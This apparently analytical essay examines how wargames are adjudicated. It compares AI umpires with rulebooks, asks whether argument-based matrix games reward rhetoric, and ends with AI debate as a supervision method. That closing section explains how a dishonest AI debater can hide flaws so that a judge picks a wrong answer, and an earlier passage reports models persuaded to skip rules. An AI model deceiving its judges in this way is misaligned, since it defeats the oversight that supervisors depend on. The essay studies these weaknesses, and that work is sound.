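Replacing Opus with Gemini under the free method changed 17.5 per cent of outcomes. Running Opus again changed 15.9 per cent, so the first figure is little evidence of a large difference between the two umpires. To separate the effect of changing umpires from the variation between runs, Epstein compared each change with the disagreement expected by chance.

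Suppose one umpire, ruling many times on the same action and the same die roll, would let it succeed in a share *a* of its rulings, and another umpire would do so in a share *b*. Two rulings by the first umpire differ with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). One ruling from each umpire differs with probability

*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) = average of the two umpires' repeat disagreement + (*a* − *b*)²

If two umpires would each pass an action nine times in ten, two rulings by the same umpire will differ 18 per cent of the time, and so will one ruling from each. Disagreement between the umpires points to a real difference only when it exceeds the average of their repeat disagreement rates. A rulebook always gives the same ruling, so its rate is zero, and the baseline for comparing it with an AI umpire is half the AI umpire's rate.

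| Change | Outcomes changed | Expected from chance | Excess, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus to Gemini, semi-rigid | 7.7% | 4.4% | 3.3 (0.5 to 6.1) |
| Opus to Gemini, free | 17.5% | 14.7% | 2.8 (−0.5 to 5.9) |
| Semi-rigid to free, Opus | 13.8% | 9.4% | 4.4 (1.6 to 7.3) |
| Semi-rigid to free, Gemini | 12.7% | 9.8% | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.5) |
| Rulebook to semi-rigid Opus | 5.0% | 1.5% | 3.6 (2.1 to 5.0) |
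| Rulebook to semi-rigid Gemini | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.7 (−0.3 to 4.1) |
| Rulebook to free Opus | 12.4% | 7.9% | 4.5 (1.1 to 8.3) |
| Rulebook to free Gemini | 11.6% | 6.7% | 4.9 (0.8 to 9.0) |

The intervals come from redrawing the nine games at random 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. Where an interval includes zero, chance could account for the whole difference. Under a stricter calculation, which leaves out one game at a time, the intervals for both swaps of Opus for Gemini include zero. The chance figure for Opus in those two rows is also partly a guess, because Epstein measured Opus's repeat disagreement inside a software agent that added its own instructions, but the swaps used Opus without the agent.

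The method's effect on repeat disagreement is much better established. Moving from semi-rigid to free adjudication raised repeat disagreement by 13.0 points for Opus and 7.4 for Gemini, and neither interval comes near zero. Giving either model a rulebook would have improved consistency more than choosing the more consistent model.

The two umpires can disagree widely about particular actions even when the excess is small, because the formula squares the gap between them. An excess of 3 points corresponds to a typical gap of about 17 percentage points in how often the two umpires would let the same action succeed on the same roll.

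### Forty changed outcomes and eight extra successes

Of the 378 actions, 271 succeeded under the rulebook and 279 under the panel. The panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so most of the changes cancelled out.

| Umpire | Outcomes changed from the rulebook | Failure to success | Success to failure | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of four | 40 | 24 | 16 | 279 |
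| Opus, free | 47 | 28 | 19 | 280 |
| Gemini, free | 44 | 12 | 32 | 251 |
| Opus, semi-rigid | 19 | 3 | 16 | 258 |
| Gemini, semi-rigid | 18 | 13 | 5 | 279 |

About one action in nine had a different result under the panel than under the rulebook. An analyst who looked only at the success rates, 72 per cent under the rulebook and 74 per cent under the panel, might miss this. If the regulator's new rule fails instead of succeeding and the laboratory's cover-up succeeds instead of failing, the number of successes stays the same but the story is quite different.

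Epstein concludes that changing the umpire mostly changes who wins and leaves the total number of successes about the same. This describes the panel well, but it fits Opus under the semi-rigid method less well. Opus changed few outcomes, but it turned 16 successes into failures and only three failures into successes, so a count of successes would partly reflect the effect. Epstein did not run the panel a second time, so nobody knows how many of its 40 changes would recur.

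Epstein also used the panel to test Mouat's advice to record the spread of the estimates. Epstein expected the panel to depart from the rulebook more often when its members disagreed. The panel departed from it in 9.1 per cent of cases where the members' estimates were close together and 10.5 per cent where they were far apart, which is almost no difference. This is a weak test, though, because a panel whose members agree may still depart from a rulebook that is wrong.

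The models on the panel could also answer "not sure", an option Epstein borrowed from Mouat's voting cards, but none did in 1,511 rulings. An answer counted as "not sure" if the model's self-reported confidence was below 0.4, and the lowest was 0.56.

### Findings that rest on a few rulings

The original exercise led to four published findings, and Epstein worked out what would have happened to each under the other umpires. Two depended on a running total, to which many actions contributed, passing a threshold, and the other two on one particular action succeeding.

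| Finding | Rulings it rests on, across nine games | Games where it appeared, rulebook | Games where it appeared, AI umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other parties adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 | 8 or 9 |
| The laboratory gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes the earlier agents' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators name a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 8 | 7 or 8 |

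The finding about the next generation of agents varied most. It appeared in every game under the panel, but the number of games in which it appeared changed each time Epstein reran an AI umpire. The finding about the release condition, which rests on 190 rulings, held in the first run of every umpire and appeared in one fewer game in one repeat.

Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind a conclusion before worrying about the quality of the umpire. The reasoning is partly sound. If a conclusion depends on one ruling and the umpire changes 15 per cent of its rulings, the conclusion will often change too, whereas small errors in a long total tend to offset each other. However, the finding about the weakness in the evidence never moved by more than one game, although it rests on only 11 rulings. A conclusion that depends on a single action is fairly safe if the action would succeed on nearly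 any roll, and one based on hundreds of rulings is fragile if the total ends close to the threshold. With only four findings to go on, the count is little more than a useful warning sign, but anyone with the records of a game can work it out.

### When the rulebook takes the player's word

Under rigid adjudication, a player normally gains nothing by exaggerating, because the figures come from a table. In Epstein's experiment, the main input was the player's own claim. A player who claims a 40 per cent chance of success faces a difficulty of 13. Claiming 80 per cent for the same action lowers the difficulty to 5 and raises the real chance of success by 40 percentage points.

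The list of reasons could improve the odds further. The chance claimed in the script averaged 58.5 per cent, but the chance under the rulebook averaged 74.3 per cent, because the modifiers added more than they took away. So this rulebook was perfectly consistent but very easy to exploit. Epstein acknowledges that calling it rigid stretches the Naval War College's definition, which assumes tables built from independent data.

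Epstein measured how closely the other umpires followed the claims by calculating the correlation between the claimed chance and the difficulty. A correlation of −1 means the difficulty falls exactly in step as the claimed chance rises, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Umpire | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rulebook | −1.00 |
| Gemini, semi-rigid | −0.93 |
| Opus, semi-rigid | −0.65 |
| Opus, free | −0.41 |
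| Gemini, free | −0.31 |
| Panel of four | +0.09 |

The semi-rigid umpires were more consistent because they had a starting number, but that number came from the player. If players had exaggerated, a semi-rigid umpire might have consistently repeated the exaggeration. The free umpires followed the players' claims less closely but changed their minds more often. A designer could probably avoid this trade-off by basing the starting number on something other than the player's claim, as Halsey Alfa does with its tables, but Epstein did not test that.

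The correlations also don't show how far the claim itself influences an umpire. An easy action should have both a high claim and a low difficulty, so an umpire who ignored the claim and judged the action well would still produce a negative correlation. Measuring the claim's influence would require submitting the same action twice, once with a claim of 40 per cent and once with 80.

A ruling includes a modifier as well as a difficulty. In one case, one panel member set a difficulty of 17 with a modifier of +9, and another set 11 with +3. Both rulings required a roll of 8 or more, a 65 per cent chance. The correlations for single umpires leave out the modifier, so they may misstate how much the claim affected the odds. The panel's figure doesn't have this problem, because Epstein converted each member's difficulty and modifier into odds before taking the median, and the panel had no modifier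 of its own.

### No correct answers to check against

These results don't show which umpire was right, since a consistent umpire can still be wrong. Epstein makes no claim about accuracy but plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings. That would at least show whether the AI umpires are more generous than people, though the wargamers could be wrong too.

The 378 actions are also less varied than you might expect from so many, because they all come from one scenario and much of the same text recurs from game to game with different die rolls. Before applying the percentages to a naval campaign, for example, someone would have to repeat the experiment with one. It would also help if somebody else ran the repeat, because Epstein's consultancy could benefit commercially if more people adopted these methods.

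The actions were scripted deliberately, so a changed ruling could not affect what a player did next. If players had reacted, their later moves would have differed, and Epstein could not have traced a changed outcome on turn five to the umpire who ruled on it. The experiment therefore measures only changes in rulings. In games where players can react, the final results could differ by more or less than these figures suggest.

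All the umpires ruled without the players present, and they knew less than a human umpire normally would because they saw only the action, a summary of the scenario, the state of the player's resources and their own earlier rulings. Better-informed umpires might rule more consistently under both methods.

### Do human umpires agree with each other?

There seems to be no published experiment in which human umpires rule separately on the same wargame moves. Burns and colleagues report Pellegrino's remark that experts' internal rules differ greatly, but the remark is based on long experience of running games, not on measurement. Opus changed 15 per cent of its rulings, but the rate for human umpires could be different. An umpire who remembered the first ruling might repeat it out of loyalty, and one who had forgotten it might be less consistent than Opus.

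*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports how closely three people and an AI umpire agreed when ruling on 500 decisions from 25 past wargames. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, it gives 0.84 to 0.92 among the people and 0.87 to 0.91 between the AI and each person. Relying on any of this would be unwise, because the paper dates from January 2026 but lists a version of its model from the last quarter of that year. It also gives 2,847 as the number of wargames in its training data, the number of campaign histories and the number of campaign plans that its experts annotated.

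Armed forces already keep some of the records that a proper comparison would need. *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication* (Yanoschik, 2011) describes a two-week American experiment with 496 participants, in which a human team could overrule a computer simulation. Anyone who thought a result was unreasonable had to fill in a form giving the time, the units involved and the change they wanted. The team included representatives of both sides, a technical expert and an analyst, and a recorder logged each request and decision.

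Yanoschik gives an example from another experiment at the same laboratory. A player asked for 15 dead soldiers back because an enemy "appeared out of nowhere". The enemy side explained that its soldier had spent about four hours creeping into the position unseen. Without both sides on the team, an umpire might easily have granted the request. The log also helps analysts interpret the computer's loss count, which may record 14 losses if a side loses ten tanks, gets four back and loses those four again. But only one team judged each request, and only once. A researcher could measure agreement by giving the same forms to a second team that had not seen the first team's decisions.

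### Other AI umpires

Armed forces have begun to try AI systems in wargame adjudication. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, a few of the College's seminars used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes an evaluation of language models as umpires, players' assistants and commanders of whole factions. The US Air Force has used a system called WarMatrix in a wargame, and Air Combat Command says human judgment remains central to its adjudication.

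Most research on AI in wargames has used it as a player. For example, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 human experts as players and did not vary the adjudication.

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduces Snow Globe, a system that can fill every role, including the umpire's. The AI umpire reads each player's plans and writes a story of what happens over the next month or year. It uses no dice and gives no odds, which makes this a very pure form of free adjudication. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" made the umpire invent riots and other events that no player had ordered. In its weaker rulings, the umpire repeated itself from one move to the next or made up plans that the players had never submitted.

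A test of Snow Globe ran a crisis between two invented countries 20 times with each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one run when both leaders wanted peace no matter what, in four when one did and the other was willing to start a war, and in 14 when both were willing to start one. This is good evidence that the players' instructions affected the result, but it can't show how much the umpire contributed, because the players' plans also varied at random from run to run. Saving one set of plans and having the umpire write the outcome 20 times would have measured how much its outcomes differed for the same plans.

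*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to checking AI rulings against a right answer. *Call of Cthulhu* is a horror role-playing game in which players describe their actions in their own words and a human umpire decides whether each action needs a die roll. The researchers collected 5,376 such descriptions, written by AI and reviewed by experienced players and umpires, and asked 22 models whether each action needed a roll. On average, the models were wrong about 3.6 per cent of plainly worded actions. When the description included a plausible but irrelevant argument, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb, they were wrong 17.1 per cent of the time.

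Nearly all the errors favoured the player. The models let 9.3 per cent of the actions that needed a roll go ahead without one, but required an unnecessary roll in fewer than one case in a thousand. The models had a clear rule to follow in every case, so players can persuade an AI umpire not to apply a rule even when it is bound by that rule.

Chen and colleagues kept only cases their human umpires agreed on, which gave them a sensible answer key but removed the disputes that would show how often people differ. They also left out persuasion, intimidation and other social skills because human umpires judge them so differently, but much of what players argue about in a matrix game is whether somebody will be persuaded. The models had to decide only whether an action needed a roll, whereas the umpire in a matrix game also has to decide how likely the action is to succeed.

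## Does deciding by argument reward rhetoric over soundness?

An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion, persuasive if it convinces its audience, and accurate if the outcome it predicts happens. An argument can have any two of these qualities without the third.

In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The next year the entomologist Walter Froggatt argued clearly, and with good reasons, that the toads would become invasive. He was right, but according to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, political and public pressure led to his warning being ignored.

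In the river-town game, suppose a player persuades everyone that the garrison will yield because its general has died. The general is alive, but the garrison yields anyway because nobody has paid its soldiers. The argument was persuasive and predicted the right outcome, but it was unsound. Another player gives good reasons to think an attack will probably succeed. Everyone accepts them, but the attack fails, as an attack with a 67 per cent chance of success does about one time in three.

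A move's odds should depend on the sound arguments for and against it. The worry about matrix games is that the odds depend on the persuasive ones:

1. The judged strength of the players' arguments sets a move's chance of success.
2. Fluency, confidence, rank and the number of reasons affect that judgment, whether or not the arguments are sound.
3. Players differ in how fluent, confident and senior they are, and in how many reasons they can produce.
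4. Nothing in the game corrects the resulting errors.

If all four premises are true, persuasive players succeed more often than their plans deserve, even when the errors are small. With two dice and a target of 7, one undeserved reason raises the chance of an evenly balanced move from 58 to 72 per cent. In a plan with three such moves, one undeserved reason for each raises the chance that all three succeed from 20 to 38 per cent.

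### How far argument sets the odds

In the usual dice version of a matrix game, only the accepted reasons and objections change the odds. But a compelling argument may need no roll, according to an introduction to matrix games quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's hobby blog post *Entering the matrix doesn’t mean exiting from #wargames* (2019).

The US Marine Corps gives argument a smaller part in its Information Warfighter Exercise, which trains staff in information operations. *The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame* (Paul, Welch and colleagues) sets out the rules, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) summarises them. Before the debate, expert judges give each action a draft score for difficulty and rank how well the team planned it. The team's presenter then gives three reasons why the action will work. The opponents take a few minutes to prepare three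 reasons why it won't, and the presenter's team may reply with up to three counterarguments. The judges score the debate and combine that score with those for difficulty and planning to set a target number for the dice.

A skilled speaker with a poor plan therefore still has to overcome the scores for difficulty and planning. But the judges may adjust those scores during the debate, so a good speech can affect all three scores. An analyst could compare the draft scores with the final ones to see which players gained most from talking.

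### What else sways a group

At the 2022 forum that Burns and colleagues summarise, Jeff Appleget, a director of wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School, warned that a group deciding by consensus needs a strong facilitator to stop the "loudest voice in the room" from dominating. The School had run 92 wargames since 2009, so his warning is based on long experience, though not on measurement. Experiments with other kinds of groups support his warning.

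Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff (2009), in *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?*, had groups of four solve maths problems together. On 94 per cent of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anybody proposed. People with dominant personalities seemed more competent to the rest of their group even when they were not. Some of the first answers were correct, so the figure overstates the advantage of speaking first. That advantage is still a concern for matrix games, because the player who wants the action always speaks first.

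Erickson, Lind and colleagues (1978), in *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting*, presented the same testimony either plainly or with many hedges and hesitations, and people found the plain speaker more credible. In a wargame, this preference would penalise a careful expert who says that a plan "might perhaps" fail.

E. Paul Torrance found that American bomber crews were more likely to accept a correct answer from the pilot than from the gunner, who ranked lowest (*Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making in Permanent and Temporary Three-Man Groups*, 1954). Some of the problems did not concern flying, so the pilot's expertise probably does not fully explain the difference.

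The effect of adding more reasons depends on how much the audience cares about the result. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students either three or nine arguments for a compulsory final exam. Students whom the exam would not affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take it found nine more persuasive only when the arguments were strong. Wargame players usually care about the result, so a long list of weak reasons may not persuade them. But a rule that adds one to the roll for every accepted reason rewards quantity anyway, unless the facilitator combines the weak ones.

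People may also give way to a majority they think is wrong. Solomon Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked 123 students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students agreed with the actors 36.8 per cent of the time, although people judging alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the students made about a quarter as many errors as they did when everyone else gave the wrong one.

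Argument can also help a group find the right answer. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave students a logic puzzle in which they had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Of those working alone, 9 per cent solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. The groups reasoned their way to the answer rather than copying a confident member. In this puzzle, anyone who sees the right answer can show the others why it is right.

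Players can check only some of the claims made in a wargame. They can measure the map to show that an army can't reach Madrid in two days, but they can't show in the same way that a crowd will believe a rumour. Persuasive speaking is therefore likely to distort rulings most on morale, politics and public opinion, subjects for which designers often choose matrix games. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise considers games about influence especially prone to bias, because they rely less on physical facts.

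### Do the best speakers know the most?

Players differ in how persuasive they are. *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis*, from Connections UK, a British conference for wargaming professionals, lists the need for "facility with language" as a weakness that may disadvantage players in multinational games. Stephen Downes-Martin's *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* describes how senior players, sponsors and the game director's own superiors often try to change a game's design, even during play. Mouat lists "Senior Officer Present" among adjudication methods.

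These differences would do less harm if the most persuasive players also knew the most. A general may speak confidently because of long experience with the subject. But in a multinational game, the person who knows the region best may speak the least fluent English. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge, since the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) reports that overconfidence is much more common than good calibration (being right as often as one expects to be).

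A facilitator could check this before play with a quiz by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, which Jones used in *Expressing Uncertainty*, a talk at Connections UK in 2025. People answer factual questions and rate their confidence from 5 (a guess) to 10 (certain). At confidence 6, a correct answer gains 9 points and a wrong one loses 11; at confidence 10, the figures are 25 and 75. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time gains an average of 1 point per question by honestly choosing 6 (0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11), but loses 15 by claiming to be certain (0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 75).

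Matrix games have no such penalty, because nobody finds out what a move's real chance of success was. A player with the same 60 per cent confidence therefore does best to sound certain. A quiz on the game's subject would at least show the facilitator which confident players are often wrong. Jones had not seen a wargame that recorded how uncertain its players were.

### When rivals bring out the truth

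Opponents can correct the error, because they have a reason to expose a bad argument. Economists have worked out when this incentive is enough.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts model a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people may withhold facts but cannot lie. If only one person reports, the decision-maker has to treat silence as bad news. For example, if a player planning a night crossing doesn't say whether the ford is guarded, a suspicious umpire assumes that it is. If informed rivals want opposite decisions, even a naive umpire can reach the right one, because whoever benefits from a fact will reveal it, as the defender would by mentioning the guards.

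Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will do the work of finding the facts. In their basic model, evidence for only one side wins the decision for that side, while evidence for both sides or neither leaves things as they are. Investigators' pay can depend only on the decision. Suppose that searching for evidence on one side costs 1 and succeeds with probability *x*. A single investigator, paid whenever the decision changes something, has a chance *x* of payment after searching one side and 2*x*(1 − *x*) after searching both. The second search therefore adds only

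2*x*(1 − *x*) − *x* = *x*(1 − 2*x*)

to the chance of being paid, because evidence for the other side may cancel what the first search found. If *x* is 0.3, the second search adds 0.12. The payment must then be at least 1/0.12, or 8.3, and the expected cost is 0.42 × 8.3, or 3.5. Two advocates, each paid only when their own side wins, each have a 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 chance of payment. A payment of 4.8 is enough for each of them, and the expected total cost is only 2. If *x* is 0.5 or more, no payment of this kind will persuade a single investigator to search both sides.

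This is a good argument for letting opponents raise objections instead of expecting a busy umpire to think of them all, but it does not show that the umpire will weigh those objections correctly.

Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, applies similar reasoning to wargames in *Conflicts in Wargames*, published by War on the Rocks. He argues that several biased advisers can improve a leader's decision if their biases differ, they debate in front of the leader, and they return to the disputed points later. He wants every wargame to have an objection phase like that of a matrix game, so that players expect others to question their claims. Asch found that a single open dissenter makes it much easier for others to disagree, which is another reason to include such a phase.

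Matrix games meet these conditions only in part:

- **Opposed interests.** In a game with two sides, the opponent nearly always wants the action to fail. In a game with six, nobody may care enough to object, or two players may agree between turns not to challenge each other. In Mouat's version, an action then succeeds without a roll.
- **Informed rivals.** An opponent who knows nothing about hacking can't expose a bad argument about it.
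- **No false claims.** Players can make claims that nothing in the game supports. Mouat's rule that they must first establish such facts helps, but they establish them by argument too.
- **Time to reconsider.** A successful argument becomes a fact for the rest of the game, as ShadowBox Training notes, so players rarely reopen it.

More time makes the last three easier to meet. Nagle describes a six-week online matrix game that the UK Fight Club, a wargaming organisation, ran with 60 participants in six time zones. Teams could research their moves and discuss their objections before raising them. The organiser thought this produced useful insights, but nobody ran the same game in an afternoon for comparison. Nagle created a platform for online matrix games, and so has an interest in the format.

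### Estimates, records and rotation

Other safeguards work even when no rival objects. Secret estimates let participants disagree with a general without saying so aloud, so they work well against the pressure to conform that Asch measured. They do much less to counter a persuasive speech that everyone has already heard.

The median has the same limit. A single extreme card has little effect on it, but if an eloquent speech raises every estimate by 15 points, the median rises by 15 points too. The spread stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the shift. In *Thumb on the scale*, the spread of the AI panel's estimates also poorly predicted which rulings would change.

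Experiments on estimation can inform whether and how participants should talk to each other. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students, in groups of 12, factual questions about Switzerland. Each student answered every question five times. When students could see the others' estimates between rounds, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the group became no more accurate.

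Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) found a benefit from discussion in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*. They asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

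The two results are compatible because the Swiss students mostly saw numbers, whereas the small groups could exchange reasons, and one group's mistakes did not spread to the others. A facilitator with 20 participants could seat them at four separate tables and combine the tables' estimates. This would stop one loud voice from dominating all 20 if the players gave the tables their arguments in writing. Written arguments hide a speaker's voice, and can hide rank if they are anonymous, but they don't hide hedging or poor English. Both experiments used questions with known answers, so neither shows that the method would work for estimating the chance of a coup.

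The UK Ministry of Defence asks umpires to record the reasons for each ruling and their confidence in it. It also wants a red team, a group whose job is to challenge assumptions, to examine the adjudication. These records help an analyst find a bad ruling afterwards and leave it out of the conclusions. To correct the game itself, somebody has to read them before the next turn, because by then players will have acted on the mistake.

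The Ministry also recommends rotating umpires between games. This helps if one umpire is easily impressed by confident speakers, but not if most people are. Rotating the players, which it also recommends, deals with the problem more directly. Suppose two plans are equally good, but the better speaker gets one extra reason accepted. That speaker's plan gets a 72 per cent chance of success and the other gets 58 per cent. If the speakers exchange plans and play again, the figures reverse, and both plans average 65 per cent. The two games together show that the difference came from the speakers, which a single game could not show.

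The influence of rank needs a separate safeguard. Guidance published by Connections UK advises against letting sponsors and other key stakeholders act as umpires or play on the Blue side, and suggests making them Red players instead. As Red players they can still influence the game, but they do not judge a plan they want to succeed.

Umpires can also start from a result that no player supplied, as in open semi-rigid adjudication, which the Ministry calls deliberative. One British game used a diagram of how factors such as poverty, crime and local stability affect each other, and the players could see how it produced each result and suggest corrections. A persuasive player then has to explain why the result should change, which is harder than proposing one when none exists. But the starting result may be wrong, and the Ministry warns that techniques for quantifying influence usually make results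 more consistent, "not necessarily more accurate".

### What role-play forecasts test

Supporters of matrix games sometimes cite research on role-play as evidence that the games predict well. Kesten Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002) compared ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts. People using their own judgment were right 28 per cent of the time, and game theorists 37 per cent. When participants took the roles of the parties and dealt with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time.

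In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether imagining the roles would work as well as acting them out. Across nine conflicts, naval postgraduate students who thought about each party's point of view were right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time, and the gain came from the interaction.

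Nobody in these studies had to turn arguments into odds, so the studies don't show that coups to which a group gives a 70 per cent chance of success would succeed 70 per cent of the time. Testing that would require a group to estimate the odds for many moves whose real outcomes were known, but not to the group.

### Persuasion is also part of politics

A defender of matrix games could reply that rewarding persuasion is realistic because persuasive leaders do better in real life. Rewarding it is realistic when players persuade the people who would make the decision in real life. If one player talks another into signing a treaty, the first player's skill has produced a real agreement within the game.

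The UK Ministry of Defence describes extending this to public opinion through what it calls a jury game. In games that Defence Research and Development Canada ran for a NATO working group in 2021, up to 50 participants played the residents of a fictional country. The teams sent messages to the residents, who talked among themselves on a closed social network, and the organisers polled the residents regularly. A message worked if it changed the residents' minds, so nobody had to argue about whether it would.

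Even then, the audience has to resemble the real one. British officers playing foreign villagers may find a message convincing because it suits British officers. The Ministry notes that one American centre recruited 223 participants who had grown up in one of the countries in its game. The mismatch is greater in an ordinary matrix game, because the speaker has to persuade the other players instead of the villagers. Arguing well that a broadcast will calm a riot doesn't show that a player could calm one. Persuasion also has no effect on physical facts, such as how long an army takes to march to Madrid.

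### Do the reasons matter more than the winner?

Another defence is that a wrong ruling does little harm if the players have given the reasons for and against the move, because the sponsor can learn from those reasons whoever wins. Similarly, a UK government booklet on wargaming says that the findings of an analytical game matter more than the gaming itself.

This works well for a single move. Over several turns, earlier rulings also determine which arguments players have reason to make later. If a fluent player wins over the garrison on turn one, nobody will discuss how to fight it on turn two.

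The best reasons may also never come up. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four choose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When each member had just part of it, only 18 per cent did, because the groups talked mostly about what everyone already knew. In a matrix game, a junior officer may be the only person who knows that the bridge can't carry tanks. If the officer stays quiet, the record won't show that an objection was missed. A facilitator would be more likely to learn of it by asking each participant for one written objection before the discussion.

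### Do rigid and free games escape the problem?

Persuasion has little effect on a combat result once the umpire has chosen the row and column of the results table, but players can still argue over that choice. Appleget told the forum that such tables can become so complicated that games need "rule lawyers" to explain them, which gives an advantage to players who know the rules well.

A confident expert can dominate the meetings where the Naval War College sets the probabilities in its tables, just as a confident player can dominate a matrix game, but the experts have more time to check the evidence.

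In free games, the influence of rhetoric depends on whether the umpires hear the players. If both sides explain their plans to an umpire in person, fluency and rank can affect the ruling much as they do in a matrix game, and there may be no formal chance to object. At the Naval War College, umpires work from written orders and may never meet the players, so how well a player speaks has no effect. But the umpires still have to persuade each other. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that anthropologists, criminologists and psychologists may disagree about the same action, and the result may then depend on which of them argues best.

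The umpire in a free game usually has no side, so the umpire's errors may fall on Blue and Red alike, whereas a persuasive player in a matrix game always argues for their own side. But players in a matrix game hear the argument and can answer it, while players in a closed free game learn only that their attack failed.

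## How the problem compares with AI debate

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors can't answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less able judge, either a person or another AI system, decides between them. A persuasive debater with a wrong answer may win, just as a persuasive player with a poor plan may succeed in a matrix game. Debate researchers can measure how often this happens because they mostly use questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't.

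### The debate protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method. Its simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both debaters learn to win more often.

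The debates are mainly for training. Afterwards, a user can simply ask for an answer, which the training should have made more honest.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They follow one line of objections until they reach a point the judge can decide, rather than listing everything about the two places. If Alice switches her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

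AI debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater facing a capable opponent does best to be honest. Irving and colleagues say this assumption should be tested in each setting. In their small test, two programs argued about which digit a picture showed by revealing a few of its pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's appearance. Irving and colleagues think debate needs evidence of this kind, since debating cannot help a judge decide whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

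### What the mathematical result assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an impossibly long time.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If she gives the correct 41,538 for the lower half, she has to claim 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

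The proof assumes that Bob can always find the half with the error, however much computing this takes, and that the dispute ends in a question small enough for the judge to answer without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because real AI systems and human judges don't meet these assumptions. They add that the same halving method can settle a dispute about a long simulation, but only if the simulation involves no randomness.

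### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with another example about primes. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If only one is false and he guesses, he has a 10 per cent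 chance of choosing it, and after a second division his chance of having guessed correctly both times is 1 per cent. He will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim, and the judge will side with Alice.

An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), guarantees that an honest debater with limited computing power can win. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which loses much of the advantage of examining only one part.

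In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can check. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger.

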